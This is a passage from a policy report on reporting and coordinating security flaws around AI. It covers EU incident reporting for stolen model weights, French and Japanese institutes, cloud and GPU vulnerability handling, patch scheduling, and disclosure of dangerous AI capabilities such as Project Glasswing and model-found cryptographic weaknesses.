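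The start of the five days is also debatable. The developer had proof of the theft on Wednesday, November 4, which gives it until Monday, November 9. But it knew on Monday, November 2 that an intruder could run commands on a server with unlocked weights in its memory. Reasonable suspicion is enough under the Code, so the AI Office could say the period began then and ended on Saturday, November 7.

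The Cyber Resilience Act clearly covers the program in this example, because customers install it. It might not cover the weights on their own, because the law defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. A chatbot that people use only through a website mostly falls outside the law, except where a product depends on the developer's servers to work. If the intruder had stolen the weights through a flaw in such a website, the AI Office might have been the only one of these recipients entitled to a report from the developer, unless NIS2 covered the developer as a cloud provider.

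It is also unclear when a model theft counts as resolved. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the developer has repaired the harm, "if possible", and has assessed and reduced the wider risks. A developer can change its encryption within weeks but can do little about a copy on a criminal's server. On a strict reading, the developer could have to keep sending updates every four weeks for as long as the stolen model is dangerous.

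A careful developer would report to both sides early and leave the legal arguments for later. The Code says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Unlike AISI or CAISI, the AI Office, which receives the report, can also investigate the developer.

### The proposed single entry point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. A company would file one report on a portal run by ENISA, and the portal would send it to every authority that needed it. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* reports that the proposal would not change what triggers a report under NIS2, what the report must contain or when it is due. ENISA would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to build the portal,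 according to a Commission presentation circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

The portal would not have helped the Dublin developer much. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six laws it would cover, including NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's data protection law. The AI Act is not on the list, so the developer would still have had to write to the AI Office separately. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry group DIGITALEUROPE asked for the AI Act to be added. That would be an easy way to get the same facts to both sides, provided the form had fields for stolen weights as well as affected versions.

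Several governments objected to the portal itself. In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden proposed an EU information point instead, in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). According to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, opponents thought the portal would be complex and might endanger information systems and national security.

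The security objection is not very convincing for reports of exploited product flaws, because ENISA already receives them. It is stronger for reports from hospitals and power companies, which could show an intruder where a country's essential services are weakest.

A vote planned for June was postponed after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21. That position would replace the EU portal with one entry point in each country, supported by an EU information point and more uniform rules for cross-border reports, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

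The Council can't negotiate until the European Parliament has its own position. Two weeks before the Council agreed on its position, Ströbele Romero (2026) wrote in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Parliament's camps were still far apart on the data package. Companies will therefore use the separate routes for some time. National entry points would suit a firm that works in one country, but a developer with a product in hospitals across Europe would depend on how well those entry points exchange reports.

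### France: a shared institute without a new agency

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on January 31, 2025, shortly before it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. INESIA is not a separate legal body. It joins four existing ones:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
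- PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms for regulators

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which serves the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises. The SGDSN is also the parent body of ANSSI, which is itself part of INESIA. In Britain, by contrast, AISI and the NCSC belong to different departments and have to arrange each piece of joint work.

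The members have complementary skills for testing AI systems. LNE knows how to design tests that other laboratories can repeat, Inria's researchers study how models fail, and ANSSI knows how attackers break into real networks. If a test exposed a flaw in commercial software, ANSSI's response team, CERT-FR, could report it to the manufacturer.

ANSSI also has legal powers that an AI evaluator normally lacks. Under a 2023 law, software publishers must notify ANSSI of significant vulnerabilities in products they supply in France, and ANSSI can require them to warn their users. This duty is broader than the EU's in that it applies even if no attacker has used the flaw. Another provision of the French defence code lets ANSSI keep secret the identity of anyone who reports a flaw to it in good faith.

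Unlike the NSA and GCHQ, ANSSI does not collect foreign intelligence, which is the job of other French services. France therefore avoids much of the conflict between fixing flaws and exploiting them, but some remains because the SGDSN works on national security across government.

INESIA was founded to analyse systemic risks to national security, support the regulation of AI, and evaluate the performance and reliability of models. Its founding tasks did not include handling reports of flaws, which is still ANSSI's job under its own powers. INESIA's effect on vulnerability management therefore depends on whether its members pass on what they find, which a shared institute makes easier but does not guarantee.

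If the developer in the worked example had its main EU office in Paris, its warning about the exploited program would go to CERT-FR. ANSSI could then ask its INESIA partners what the model can do and whether stolen weights would make the attack more serious. The formal report on the theft would still go to the AI Office in Brussels.

### Japan: AI testers beside the reporting desk

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry. IPA has received reports of software flaws since 2004. Both functions are therefore in the same agency, which makes them more closely connected than INESIA's members are.

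The reporting system still involves two organisations. A person who finds a flaw in a software product reports it to IPA, which checks the report and passes it to JPCERT/CC. JPCERT/CC finds the manufacturer and agrees on a publication date, and both organisations publish the result on a shared site, Japan Vulnerability Notes. For a flaw in a particular website, IPA contacts the owner directly. The system relies on a ministry notice and on cooperation from manufacturers, so it lacks the compulsory deadlines of the Cyber Resilience Act.

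Japan's AI Safety Institute works mostly on evaluation methods and standards, though Digital Watch also lists cybersecurity measures and an AI testbed among the institute's subjects. In September 2024 the institute published a guide to red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The guide covers weaknesses such as prompt injection and explains the process from planning the attacks to drawing up improvements. It mainly helps an organisation repair its own AI system. The reporting desk and JPCERT/CC have to handle flaws in software libraries that many companies use.

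Japan's arrangement makes some kinds of help easy because IPA's analysts and the AI testers would not need an agreement between departments. The analysts could ask the testers whether a reported safeguard bypass is dangerous, and the testers could ask the analysts how to write up a flaw they found by accident. Confidentiality would still limit what they could share, because someone who reports a flaw to IPA expects only the people handling the case to see it.

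The institute's staffing makes that limit more important. Digital Watch reports that many of its members, including some leaders, work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry. This brings in people who know how companies build and use AI, but a tester may work for a competitor of the company whose product has an unfixed flaw. IPA could handle this conflict by giving the testers a description of the weakness without the manufacturer's name, or by letting only full-time staff see embargoed reports.

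Housing the institute in IPA also connects it to only part of Japan's cyber defence. The National Cybersecurity Office, which leads government policy and coordinates the response to major attacks, is in the Cabinet Secretariat. If the institute found that a new model could break into company networks, as AISI did with Zero Energy, IPA could advise businesses, but a national response would also need the National Cybersecurity Office. IPA and JPCERT/CC already have what they need to handle ordinary software flaws.

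## What would joint handling of flaws in AI compute and cloud systems involve?

AI compute is the chips, servers, networks and supporting software that developers use to train and run AI models. Much of it is in clouds, where customers rent computing from an operator and often share its machines. A single flaw can involve a chipmaker, an open-source project, a cloud operator and several AI developers. Neither Gold Eagle nor the EU's reporting laws include a procedure specifically for such flaws, but most of the parts needed for such a procedure already exist.

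### The layers of AI compute

| Layer | Who can repair it | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and firmware, the chips' built-in software | The chipmaker writes the fix, and whoever runs the server installs it | Anything in the server's memory, including model weights |
| Drivers and host software, which let programs use the chips and divide a server among customers | The chipmaker for drivers; the operating system's maintainers or the cloud operator for the rest | The work of every customer on that server |
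| Container and scheduling software, which packages jobs and assigns them to servers | The company or open-source project that makes it, though the operator or customer must install the fix | Other customers' jobs on the same server, or on many servers if the flaw is in the scheduler |
| Cloud control systems, which manage identities, storage and logs | The cloud operator alone | Many customers' stored weights, training data and logs |
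| Model-serving software and related AI platforms | The software's maker, the cloud operator or the AI developer | Users' prompts and answers, account credentials and sometimes the weights |

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for 2026 give examples from most of these layers. At the lowest layer, customers can rent "confidential" machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the cloud operator can't read it. In April, Google disclosed a flaw in AMD's firmware that could have let a malicious hypervisor (the program that divides a server into virtual machines) bypass this protection. An AI developer that relied on the encryption to protect its weights would have been exposed to the cloud operator.

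A flaw in the hypervisor, disclosed in July, could have let one customer break out of a virtual machine and take over the physical server. Google replaced the faulty code while its servers kept running. Repairs to container software went less smoothly. On June 18, Google announced critical flaws in containerd, which runs containers on its servers. It added fixed versions over the next two days, but the patches for servers running Ubuntu were still not ready by then.

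The clearest AI case came in February and involved a flaw in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building models. The flaw could have let an attacker run code in other customers' environments, steal their models or tamper with them. Google had already fixed it and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

The rental contract also affects who fixes a flaw. A business that pays for a finished chatbot service patches nothing, while a developer that rents "bare metal" (whole servers without the operator's software on top) has to patch most of the software itself. The leading AI companies generally choose bare metal and give the operator only read-only access to their systems, according to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026).

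Nanos and colleagues had reason to recommend such caution. From April to July they tested 32 clusters of servers from 25 "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. They found old software with publicly known flaws, some more than three years old, and settings that let one customer see or reach another's work. These problems exposed information about customers including banks, AI companies and a national intelligence agency. The test was not a random sample, and the firm behind it, SemiAnalysis, sells research on this industry. But the problems were real, since either the providers confirmed the repairs in writing or the testers checked them.

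### Why a repaired cloud flaw may have no CVE number

When a cloud operator repairs its own service, every customer gets the repair at once. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) presents this as an advantage over ordinary patches, which customers have to install. Because customers don't have to act, many cloud flaws have no CVE number. A 2019 rule allowed a number for a cloud flaw if it "requires customer or peer action to resolve". Microsoft generally assigned no number when it fixed a flaw and nobody else had to act.

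In June 2024, Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that it would start assigning CVE numbers to critical cloud flaws even if customers had nothing to install. Google Cloud did the same that November, as Kovacs reported in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Both companies tag these records "exclusively-hosted-service" so that customers can filter out those that need no action. An example is CIRCL's *CVE-2026-41105*, the record of a flaw in Microsoft's Azure monitoring service.

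Amazon's conditions are narrower. According to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, a flaw must score at least 4.0 out of 10. It must also either require customers to act or assess the impact, or be likely to become public. A severe flaw that Amazon's own staff found and quietly fixed could fail the second condition. Under Oracle's *Disclosure Policies*, the company gives cloud customers only summaries of its penetration tests for specific products.

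The current rules favour openness but leave the decision with the provider. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) recommend publishing and numbering a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if others need to act or assess their risk. They don't require this, and the provider judges what counts as significant. The rules also forbid a CNA from numbering a flaw that nobody intends to make public, so a flaw that is fixed silently can't have a number.

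In June, Google disclosed a flaw in its logging service that could have continuously sent a customer's sensitive logs to an outsider. It rated the flaw medium severity and listed no CVE number. Google disclosed some flaws that did have CVE numbers long after fixing them. According to Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* for the autumn, on June 28 the company fixed a critical flaw that let a user run code on shared production servers, and it disclosed the flaw on September 28. It disclosed another flaw, which let users copy data from disks without permission, eight weeks after fixing it.

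A record of a serious flaw can still matter after the repair, because a customer may need to find out whether an intruder got in beforehand. When Google fixed a flaw in Firebase Studio, a programming service, in June, it suggested that customers who had stored secret keys there might replace them. An AI developer can't recall stolen weights the way it can replace a key. While its access logs still exist, it needs to know the dates between which the flaw was open. For minor flaws, the argument against another record is convincing, because the flaw is gone and the record would only add to the backlog that NIST already can't analyse.

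Independently built clouds can contain the same flaw because they use the same open-source parts or similar designs, as Sara Ann Brackett pointed out in a March 2026 brief for the Atlantic Council, a think tank. If one operator fixes the flaw silently, its rivals have no reason to look for it. The security company Wiz supports a public database of cloud flaws to fill this gap, but in late 2024 it held only about 200 entries, covering 16 years.

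### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw, from report to patch

In 2025 Wiz researchers found a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers use NVIDIA's chips. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the host server's operating system with other containers. The toolkit runs a privileged set-up step on the host when a container starts, and a malicious container could interfere with that step and take over the server. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* warned that the attacker could then steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on a shared server.

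The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, scored 9.0 out of 10. Wiz says it reported the flaw to NVIDIA on May 17, at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. The contest's organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, dates the report to June 5 in *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025). The organiser may have sent its formal report some weeks after the researchers showed NVIDIA the attack. NVIDIA published its bulletin and the CVE number on July 15, so the embargo lasted 59 days by Wiz's date and 40 by the organiser's.

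Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw. For servers that couldn't upgrade immediately, NVIDIA offered a setting that turned off the vulnerable step. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, listed the fixed version the next day, and Wiz published its account on July 17. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, relayed NVIDIA's warning in *CVE-2025-23266*.

CISA played a small public role. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266*, it added a short assessment on July 18 that recorded total technical impact, but no known exploitation and no easy way to automate an attack. None of these accounts mentions an AI safety institute. They also don't show whether cloud operators received the patch before July 15, which is the most important detail in the timeline for customers who can't patch the host.

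Wiz advised operators to start with servers that run containers from untrusted or public sources. It added that internet exposure was irrelevant because the attack arrives inside the container. CISA's 2026 patching directive would have worked badly in this case. An AI server behind a firewall would have received a "no" on three of the directive's four questions, those on internet exposure, known attacks and automation. A cloud operator that adopted those questions could have put a server full of customers' models near the back of the queue.

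Wiz had already disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier. It recommends that operators stop relying on containers alone to separate customers and add a stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. This would limit the damage from future flaws even if attackers find them first, which disclosure procedures cannot do.

### A joint procedure

A joint procedure would have seven steps. Vendors, cloud providers and cybersecurity agencies already carry out parts of most of them, usually separately. The last column lists what governments and companies would have to add.

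| Step | Who would do it | What exists | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared intake | Cybersecurity agency or its coordinator | VINCE, and the reporting pages of vendors and clouds | A label for flaws in AI compute that alerts the AI safety institute |
| Technical validation | Vendor, or the cloud operator for its own service | Vendors' and operators' security teams | A check for the same flaw at other clouds |
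| Assessment of the stakes for AI | AI safety institute, with the developers affected | The institutes' tests of models | The assessment itself |
| Embargo list | Vendor, with the agency settling disputes | NVIDIA's early-notice programme for clouds | Public criteria for joining, common to several vendors |
| Repair order | Cloud operator, advised by the agency and institute | CISA's deadlines for federal agencies | Priorities that reflect the models at risk |
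| Confirmation | Cloud operator and an outside tester | Voluntary audits and retests | Reports to the agency on how many servers remain unpatched |
| Publication | Vendor or cloud operator, then the agency | CVE records and advisories | Dates of exposure for serious cloud flaws |

A researcher who finds a flaw like NVIDIA's could report it to NVIDIA, to a cloud or to CERT/CC. Large clouds have established channels for reports, and CoreWeave, an AI cloud, invites outsiders to report flaws under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for reports. A shared intake should leave these channels in place and take the cases that cross company boundaries. CERT/CC could then use the label to tell CAISI that such a case exists without sending it the working attack.

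A vendor can validate a flaw in its own software by reproducing it, but only the cloud operator can check a hosted service. Amazon already passes reports about other companies' products to those companies. Under the CVE rules, a supplier that assigns CVE IDs to its own flaws must also notify the maker of a faulty component it uses, if that maker assigns CVE IDs too. Reports can therefore reach the maker, but there is no dependable way to alert a rival cloud with the same weakness. The agency could do this by sending each operator a short description of the weakness and asking for a yes or no, within a few days, on whether its service is affected.

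Outsiders can help with this check only if it is legal for them to do so. Amazon's promise not to sue researchers doesn't cover unauthorised access to another customer's environment. Testers can work within that limit by renting two accounts and attacking one from the other, as Nanos and colleagues did at one provider.

The institute would assess what a flaw puts at risk for AI, which nobody does now. A severity score of 9.0 doesn't indicate whether the affected server holds a shop's recommendation system or the weights of a model that can break into company networks. The institute could rank models by the harm their theft would cause, using tests it has already run. If an intruder could have altered a model, its developer should compare the weights with a trusted copy. If they don't match, the institute may need to repeat its safety tests.

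The AI safety institute could give developers a few broad categories of danger, and each developer could tell its cloud operator which servers belong in the highest category. The government would then never hold a list of where every important model runs, which is safer because a thief would want that list. This relies on developers to classify their own models honestly, but they have a strong interest in protecting those models.

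NVIDIA runs an embargo programme that tells enrolled clouds about flaws before they are disclosed, so that patches can be ready on the day of publication. Nanos and colleagues urge every neocloud to join. Oracle gives no individual customer advance notice, on the ground that this protects all customers equally. Oracle's rule is simple, reduces the risk of a leak, and suits software that each customer patches for itself. On a shared server, however, only the operator can install the patch, so giving it advance notice can protect hundreds of customers.

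The list of companies told about a flaw in AI compute before publication should include developers that rent bare metal, since they install their own patches. It should also set minimum security standards for its members. A neocloud that exposes customers' data to other customers is unlikely to protect the details of an unfixed flaw, yet it may be the operator that most needs the warning. The vendor could send such a company a temporary protective setting first and the full explanation on publication day.

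Nanos and colleagues also relay an argument that embargoes have become pointless. A newly released model that finds a flaw for one researcher will probably find it for others, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, wrote that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". This is a good reason to keep embargoes short, and the 124 days to which AMD recently held a researcher, by Nanos and colleagues' account, are hard to defend. But Nanos and colleagues' own data from several core AI programs showed no clear rise in published flaws, and an operator with thousands of servers benefits from even three days' notice.

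Cloud customers can't inspect the host beneath their own virtual machine, so they rely on the operator to confirm that it has been patched. Nanos and colleagues offer a free tool that checks the software versions a customer can see. For software that customers can't see, operators could tell the agency what share of their servers they had patched, and an independent tester could check a sample. If a patch needs a restart to take effect, the agency should count a server as patched only after it has restarted.

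For a flaw in a vendor's product, publishing the ordinary advisory and CVE record is enough. For a serious flaw in a hosted service, the operator should also publish when the flaw first appeared, when it was fixed, and whether the logs contain evidence that anyone exploited it. If the logs don't go back far enough to tell, the operator should say so.

### Patching 10,000 servers

Choosing the repair order is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a cloud has 10,000 servers, each with eight AI chips, and a patch takes each server out of use for two hours. If the operator patches everything at once, 80,000 chips stop for two hours, a loss of 160,000 chip-hours. If it patches 500 servers at a time, the work takes 20 batches and 40 hours. Only 4,000 chips are idle at any moment, but the total loss is the same.

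The difference is in exposure. The first batch goes offline immediately, but the last one runs with the flaw for 38 hours.

| Servers patched at a time | Chips idle at once | Total time | Average wait before repair starts | Server-hours spent running with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 2 hours | None | 0 |
| 2,000 | 16,000 | 10 hours | 4 hours | 40,000 |
| 500 | 4,000 | 40 hours | 19 hours | 190,000 |

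The average wait is half the downtime per server multiplied by one less than the number of batches. For 20 batches and two hours' downtime per server, the average wait is 1 × 19, or 19 hours.

Severity determines how much those hours matter. Suppose hardly anyone knows about the flaw, and attackers succeed once in every 10 million exposed server-hours. Patching in batches of 500 then carries about a 2 percent chance of losing a server. If the attack is public and succeeds once in every 10,000 server-hours, the operator should expect to lose about 19 servers. These rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones in time, but even a rough guess can distinguish the two cases. In the second case, an operator whose servers hold valuable weights should probably stop all of them.

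Spare capacity makes patching less disruptive for customers. If 500 of the servers are idle, the operator can patch those first, move customers' work onto them, patch the 500 that this frees, and so on. The job still takes 40 hours, but customers lose little besides the time it takes to move. With 2,000 idle servers, it takes 10 hours. Spare AI chips are expensive, but an operator that rents out every one loses its least disruptive way to patch quickly.

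The best way to patch also depends on the type of work. For a chatbot service, batches are better because the remaining servers can keep answering users. In a large training run, however, the chips constantly exchange results, so the whole run may stop if some of them drop out. If a run needed all 10,000 servers, patching 500 at a time would halt it for the full 40 hours. That would waste 3.2 million chip-hours, 20 times as much as patching everything at once. The developer would do better to save the run's progress, stop for two hours and restart.

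Patching in a good order can remove most of the danger without stopping all the servers. Suppose only 1,000 of them run containers from outside customers, which makes them the ones to prioritize under Wiz's advice on the NVIDIA flaw. If the operator patches these in the first two batches, they are exposed for a total of 1,000 server-hours, compared with an average of about 19,000 if the order is random. A temporary setting that turns off the vulnerable step also helps. If the operator could apply it everywhere within an hour, without downtime, no server would be exposed for longer than that, and the full patch could follow at a convenient pace.

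Starting with a small batch also means that a faulty patch breaks only a few servers. An operator in a hurry could test the patch on 50 servers for two hours and then patch the rest at once.

All these schedules assume that a patch exists. On May 14, 2026, Google published a bulletin on Fragnesia, a Linux flaw that could let an attacker break out of a container. It listed fixed versions for its Ubuntu servers on July 16. During a two-month wait, the temporary defence matters most, and the choice between two hours and 40 hours matters little.

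### The Atlantic Council's proposals

Brackett's brief for the Atlantic Council comes closest to proposing a joint procedure. It wants AI safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies to share information and coordinate on vulnerabilities instead of working in "parallel silos", starting with the United States and Britain and then extending to the EU. It doesn't explain who would tell whom, or when. Its other recommendations are more specific:

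- The national cyber director's office should lead a government-backed system for sharing data on cloud flaws, misconfigurations and attacks, with priority for weaknesses that several large clouds share.
- Homeland Security should set up the long-planned AI-ISAC.
- Congress should renew the 2015 information-sharing law and give CISA and NIST steady funding for their vulnerability databases.
- Congress should bring back the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated a 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service before the administration dissolved it in early 2025, and give it enough staff and the power to demand evidence.

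The data system would fill the largest gap in the procedure, which is the lack of a route between rival clouds. Brackett's case for making disclosure less voluntary is also strong, because a provider that decides which of its own flaws are critical also determines what the public data shows, and the public can't check its judgement.

Brackett's proposal is weaker on who should lead. Brackett picks the national cyber director's office so that CISA can stay focused on protecting government and critical infrastructure, but that office mainly makes policy, and matching flaws across clouds is daily technical work. CERT/CC already has a platform and contacts for it. Large cloud providers could also object that publishing every minor flaw would bury the important ones. A sensible compromise would be to publish serious flaws individually and report the rest only as yearly totals by type of mistake.

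The review board would help only after a disaster, but it could establish what the operator knew and when, which cloud customers can't find out for themselves. Without the power to demand evidence, it would depend on the company under investigation to cooperate.

### The data-centre provisions of the June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA and other security agencies until October 3 to develop their partnerships with "willing" companies on protecting AI compute. Besides sharing intelligence, testing systems jointly and giving technical support, the agencies may help vet staff and improve the physical and digital security of data centres.

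These offers suit the problem well because the NSA may know that a foreign service is trying to steal a particular company's weights, which no cloud operator could learn from its own logs. The NSA's technical support could also help smaller clouds of the kind that Nanos and colleagues tested. A separate provision calls for baseline AI security practices, and the memorandum's definition of AI technology covers everything from chips and servers to cloud services and applications. The baseline binds only the national security agencies, but cloud companies that want to sell to those agencies may adopt it more widely.

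The memorandum has serious gaps as a basis for joint handling, though. Its list of recipients omits the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI. The homeland security secretary has a role in the baseline but not in the data-centre partnerships, so CISA isn't guaranteed a role in them. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again, at least outside the classified annex. It also doesn't require the NSA to report flaws it finds in a data centre to the product's maker. A company that invites the NSA into its data centre should ask for a written promise to do so, because the agency has an interest in keeping some flaws for intelligence work.

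The partnerships also come with a political condition, because the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, discusses the memorandum, which readers largely took as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on government use. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* described closer collaboration for companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, so a company in dispute with the Pentagon need not lose all contact. But its servers would be just as attractive to a foreign thief during the dispute, and an exception that expires each year is a poor way to protect them.

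### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported that the new sector would include leading models and their weights, data centres, AI chips and the platforms that serve models. The government currently recognises 16 sectors, such as energy and water, and CISA leads eight of them.

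Designation gives companies access to federal help, often free, including incident response, security software and current threat intelligence. It would also give them one agency to call. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, argued that CISA is the right choice because it already deals with problems that cross sectors. A flaw in a container toolkit is such a problem, since it could affect models at a bank, a hospital and an AI developer at the same time.

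Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects the government to eventually treat leading models as critical infrastructure, but thinks it could do so through an existing sector such as information technology. He noted that the space and cloud industries have also asked for their own designations, and predicted that agencies would fight over who leads on AI security. Commerce and the Treasury have both taken larger roles under Trump and have no obvious reason to give them up.

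The definition is also very broad. A chip factory, a data centre and a file of model weights need different protection, and existing sectors already cover parts of chip factories and data centres. A designation limited to the shared computing that leading models run on would overlap less with those sectors and give CISA a list of companies it could realistically get to know.

CISA's capacity is the harder problem. The proposal would add some of the world's richest companies to the agency's workload in the same month that it cut back its free security assessments. Those companies can afford their own security teams, so the designation would need to put smaller clouds first, where federal help would do more. Even then, it would not require anyone to patch a server. Its value would depend on whether CISA used the new relationship to build the shared intake and embargo list. CISA could begin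 that work with NVIDIA and a few cloud operators without waiting for a designation.

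## Who is told when an AI model finds a serious flaw or breaks into a real system?

Disclosure of a flaw normally begins with a report to whoever can fix it. That rule is little help when the discovery is that a model can break into company networks, or when a model has already entered a third party's computer during a test. In 2026, the model's developer usually decided whom to tell and when.

### A 2024 plan for reporting dangerous capabilities

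In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for reporting what AI models can do, nearly two years before Anthropic announced Mythos. They called the most worrying abilities "dual-use" because many can also help defenders. For example, a model that can break into a power company can also find the weak points the company should repair. They based the plan loosely on how software flaws are disclosed and revised it as they interviewed 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks and universities.

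Under the plan, whoever discovers such an ability reports it to a coordinator, preferably one inside the US government. The finder could be the developer, a contractor that tests models, an independent researcher or a government body such as CAISI. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to "defenders" who can act on the danger. These would include CISA and cloud operators for a cyber threat, and companies that make DNA to order for a biological one.

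O'Brien and colleagues describe an example in which a developer finds, partway through training, that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who tells CISA. CISA independently checks the test result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then work with the developer to find flaws in essential services so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile country builds a model of similar ability and uses it to attack, but the attack has minimal effect.

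Reporting an AI model's hacking ability differs from reporting a software bug mainly because nobody can patch a capability. The maker of a faulty file-transfer server can fix it, and the danger shrinks as customers install the new version. An AI developer can restrict its own model, but other developers will probably build one with the same ability. A lasting fix has to be made in the networks that such models could attack, and most of the people who run them have no connection with the developer.

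An embargo on a bug gives the product's maker time to write a patch, whereas secrecy in the 2024 plan gives defenders time to prepare. That secrecy works only if hostile actors don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it.

O'Brien and colleagues expected many finders to stay silent. A developer might worry that officials would leak its trade secrets, or that comparing test results with a rival would break antitrust law. A researcher who got a model to work out nuclear secrets could face prosecution for possessing them. If a contractor and a developer disagreed about how serious a finding was, they had no clear way to settle it.

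The United States has since adopted parts of the plan, mostly for cyber threats and mostly as voluntary arrangements.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A government coordinator for reports about capabilities, with stronger duties to report | No such coordinator; Gold Eagle handles software flaws |
| A lead agency for each type of danger | Partly adopted for cyber: the NSA decides which models cross the threshold |
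| Money for the AI safety institute to help other agencies test models | Several agencies test models, but CAISI's budget is small |
| A shared way to describe and rank reports | The government's cyber thresholds are classified |
| A way for outside researchers to report to developers | Some developers have one, often as a bounty programme |
| Response plans and working relationships between developers and defenders | Uneven; the White House task force is working on incident reporting |
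| Use of new capabilities for defence | Adopted through Project Glasswing and the order on early access for trusted partners |

The most important gap is the lack of a coordinator. In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collected some mandatory reports on advanced models under an order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. A developer with alarming test results can now go to CAISI, the NSA, CISA or the White House, and whichever it picks may not tell the others.

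The example's timing also looks optimistic. In it, defenders had a year before an adversary caught up, but AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to six months. A small water utility can't replace much old equipment in that time.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic did something close to the 2024 plan, but without a coordinator. Its Project Glasswing programme gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

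Anthropic, not a government agency, chose most of these defenders. Starting with large software makers was sensible because one repair by such a company can protect millions of customers. This approach was less reliable for protecting hospitals and utilities that depend on old or specialised products whose makers were not in the programme. A government coordinator might have chosen differently, though CISA's staff shortages give some reason to doubt that it would have done so quickly.

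In the 2024 example, CISA tests the model itself before it warns others. But with Mythos, it relied for about two months on what Anthropic and other agencies told it, because it reportedly lacked full access to the model.

Anthropic also told the public about the model's abilities when the programme began. Adversaries could then learn that such a model was possible, so Anthropic relied on keeping them from getting access to the model itself. Announcing it was probably the right choice, because more than 40 organisations could hardly have kept the secret for long, and the announcement let everyone else start preparing for a rush of patches. But agencies abroad had little warning, as an official at the EU's cybersecurity agency complained.

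The flaws that Mythos found still had to reach the people who could fix them. A participant that scans its own product can fix the flaws itself, so nobody else needs to know until the patch is ready. But if a bank finds a flaw in an open-source library and quietly repairs only its own copy, every other user of the library remains exposed. The rules on what participants may tell outsiders, including maintainers, CISA and competitors, therefore matter about as much as the rules on who gets into the programme.

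### Three sets of findings about cryptography

Cryptography is harder to repair than most software because a weakness in the mathematics may force people to replace an encryption method in every product that uses it, which can take years. In the second half of 2026, AI models produced at least three sets of findings about such weaknesses, and these sets are easy to confuse.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It also describes a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so Anthropic could explain both openly.

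The second set came out on November 30 and concerned lattices, the mathematics behind the "post-quantum" standards that NIST chose to replace today's encryption. An unreleased Anthropic model had found a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

The third set is secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

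### Who heard about the secret weaknesses, and when

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before December 2 | Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government, which worked with them on what to disclose and when |
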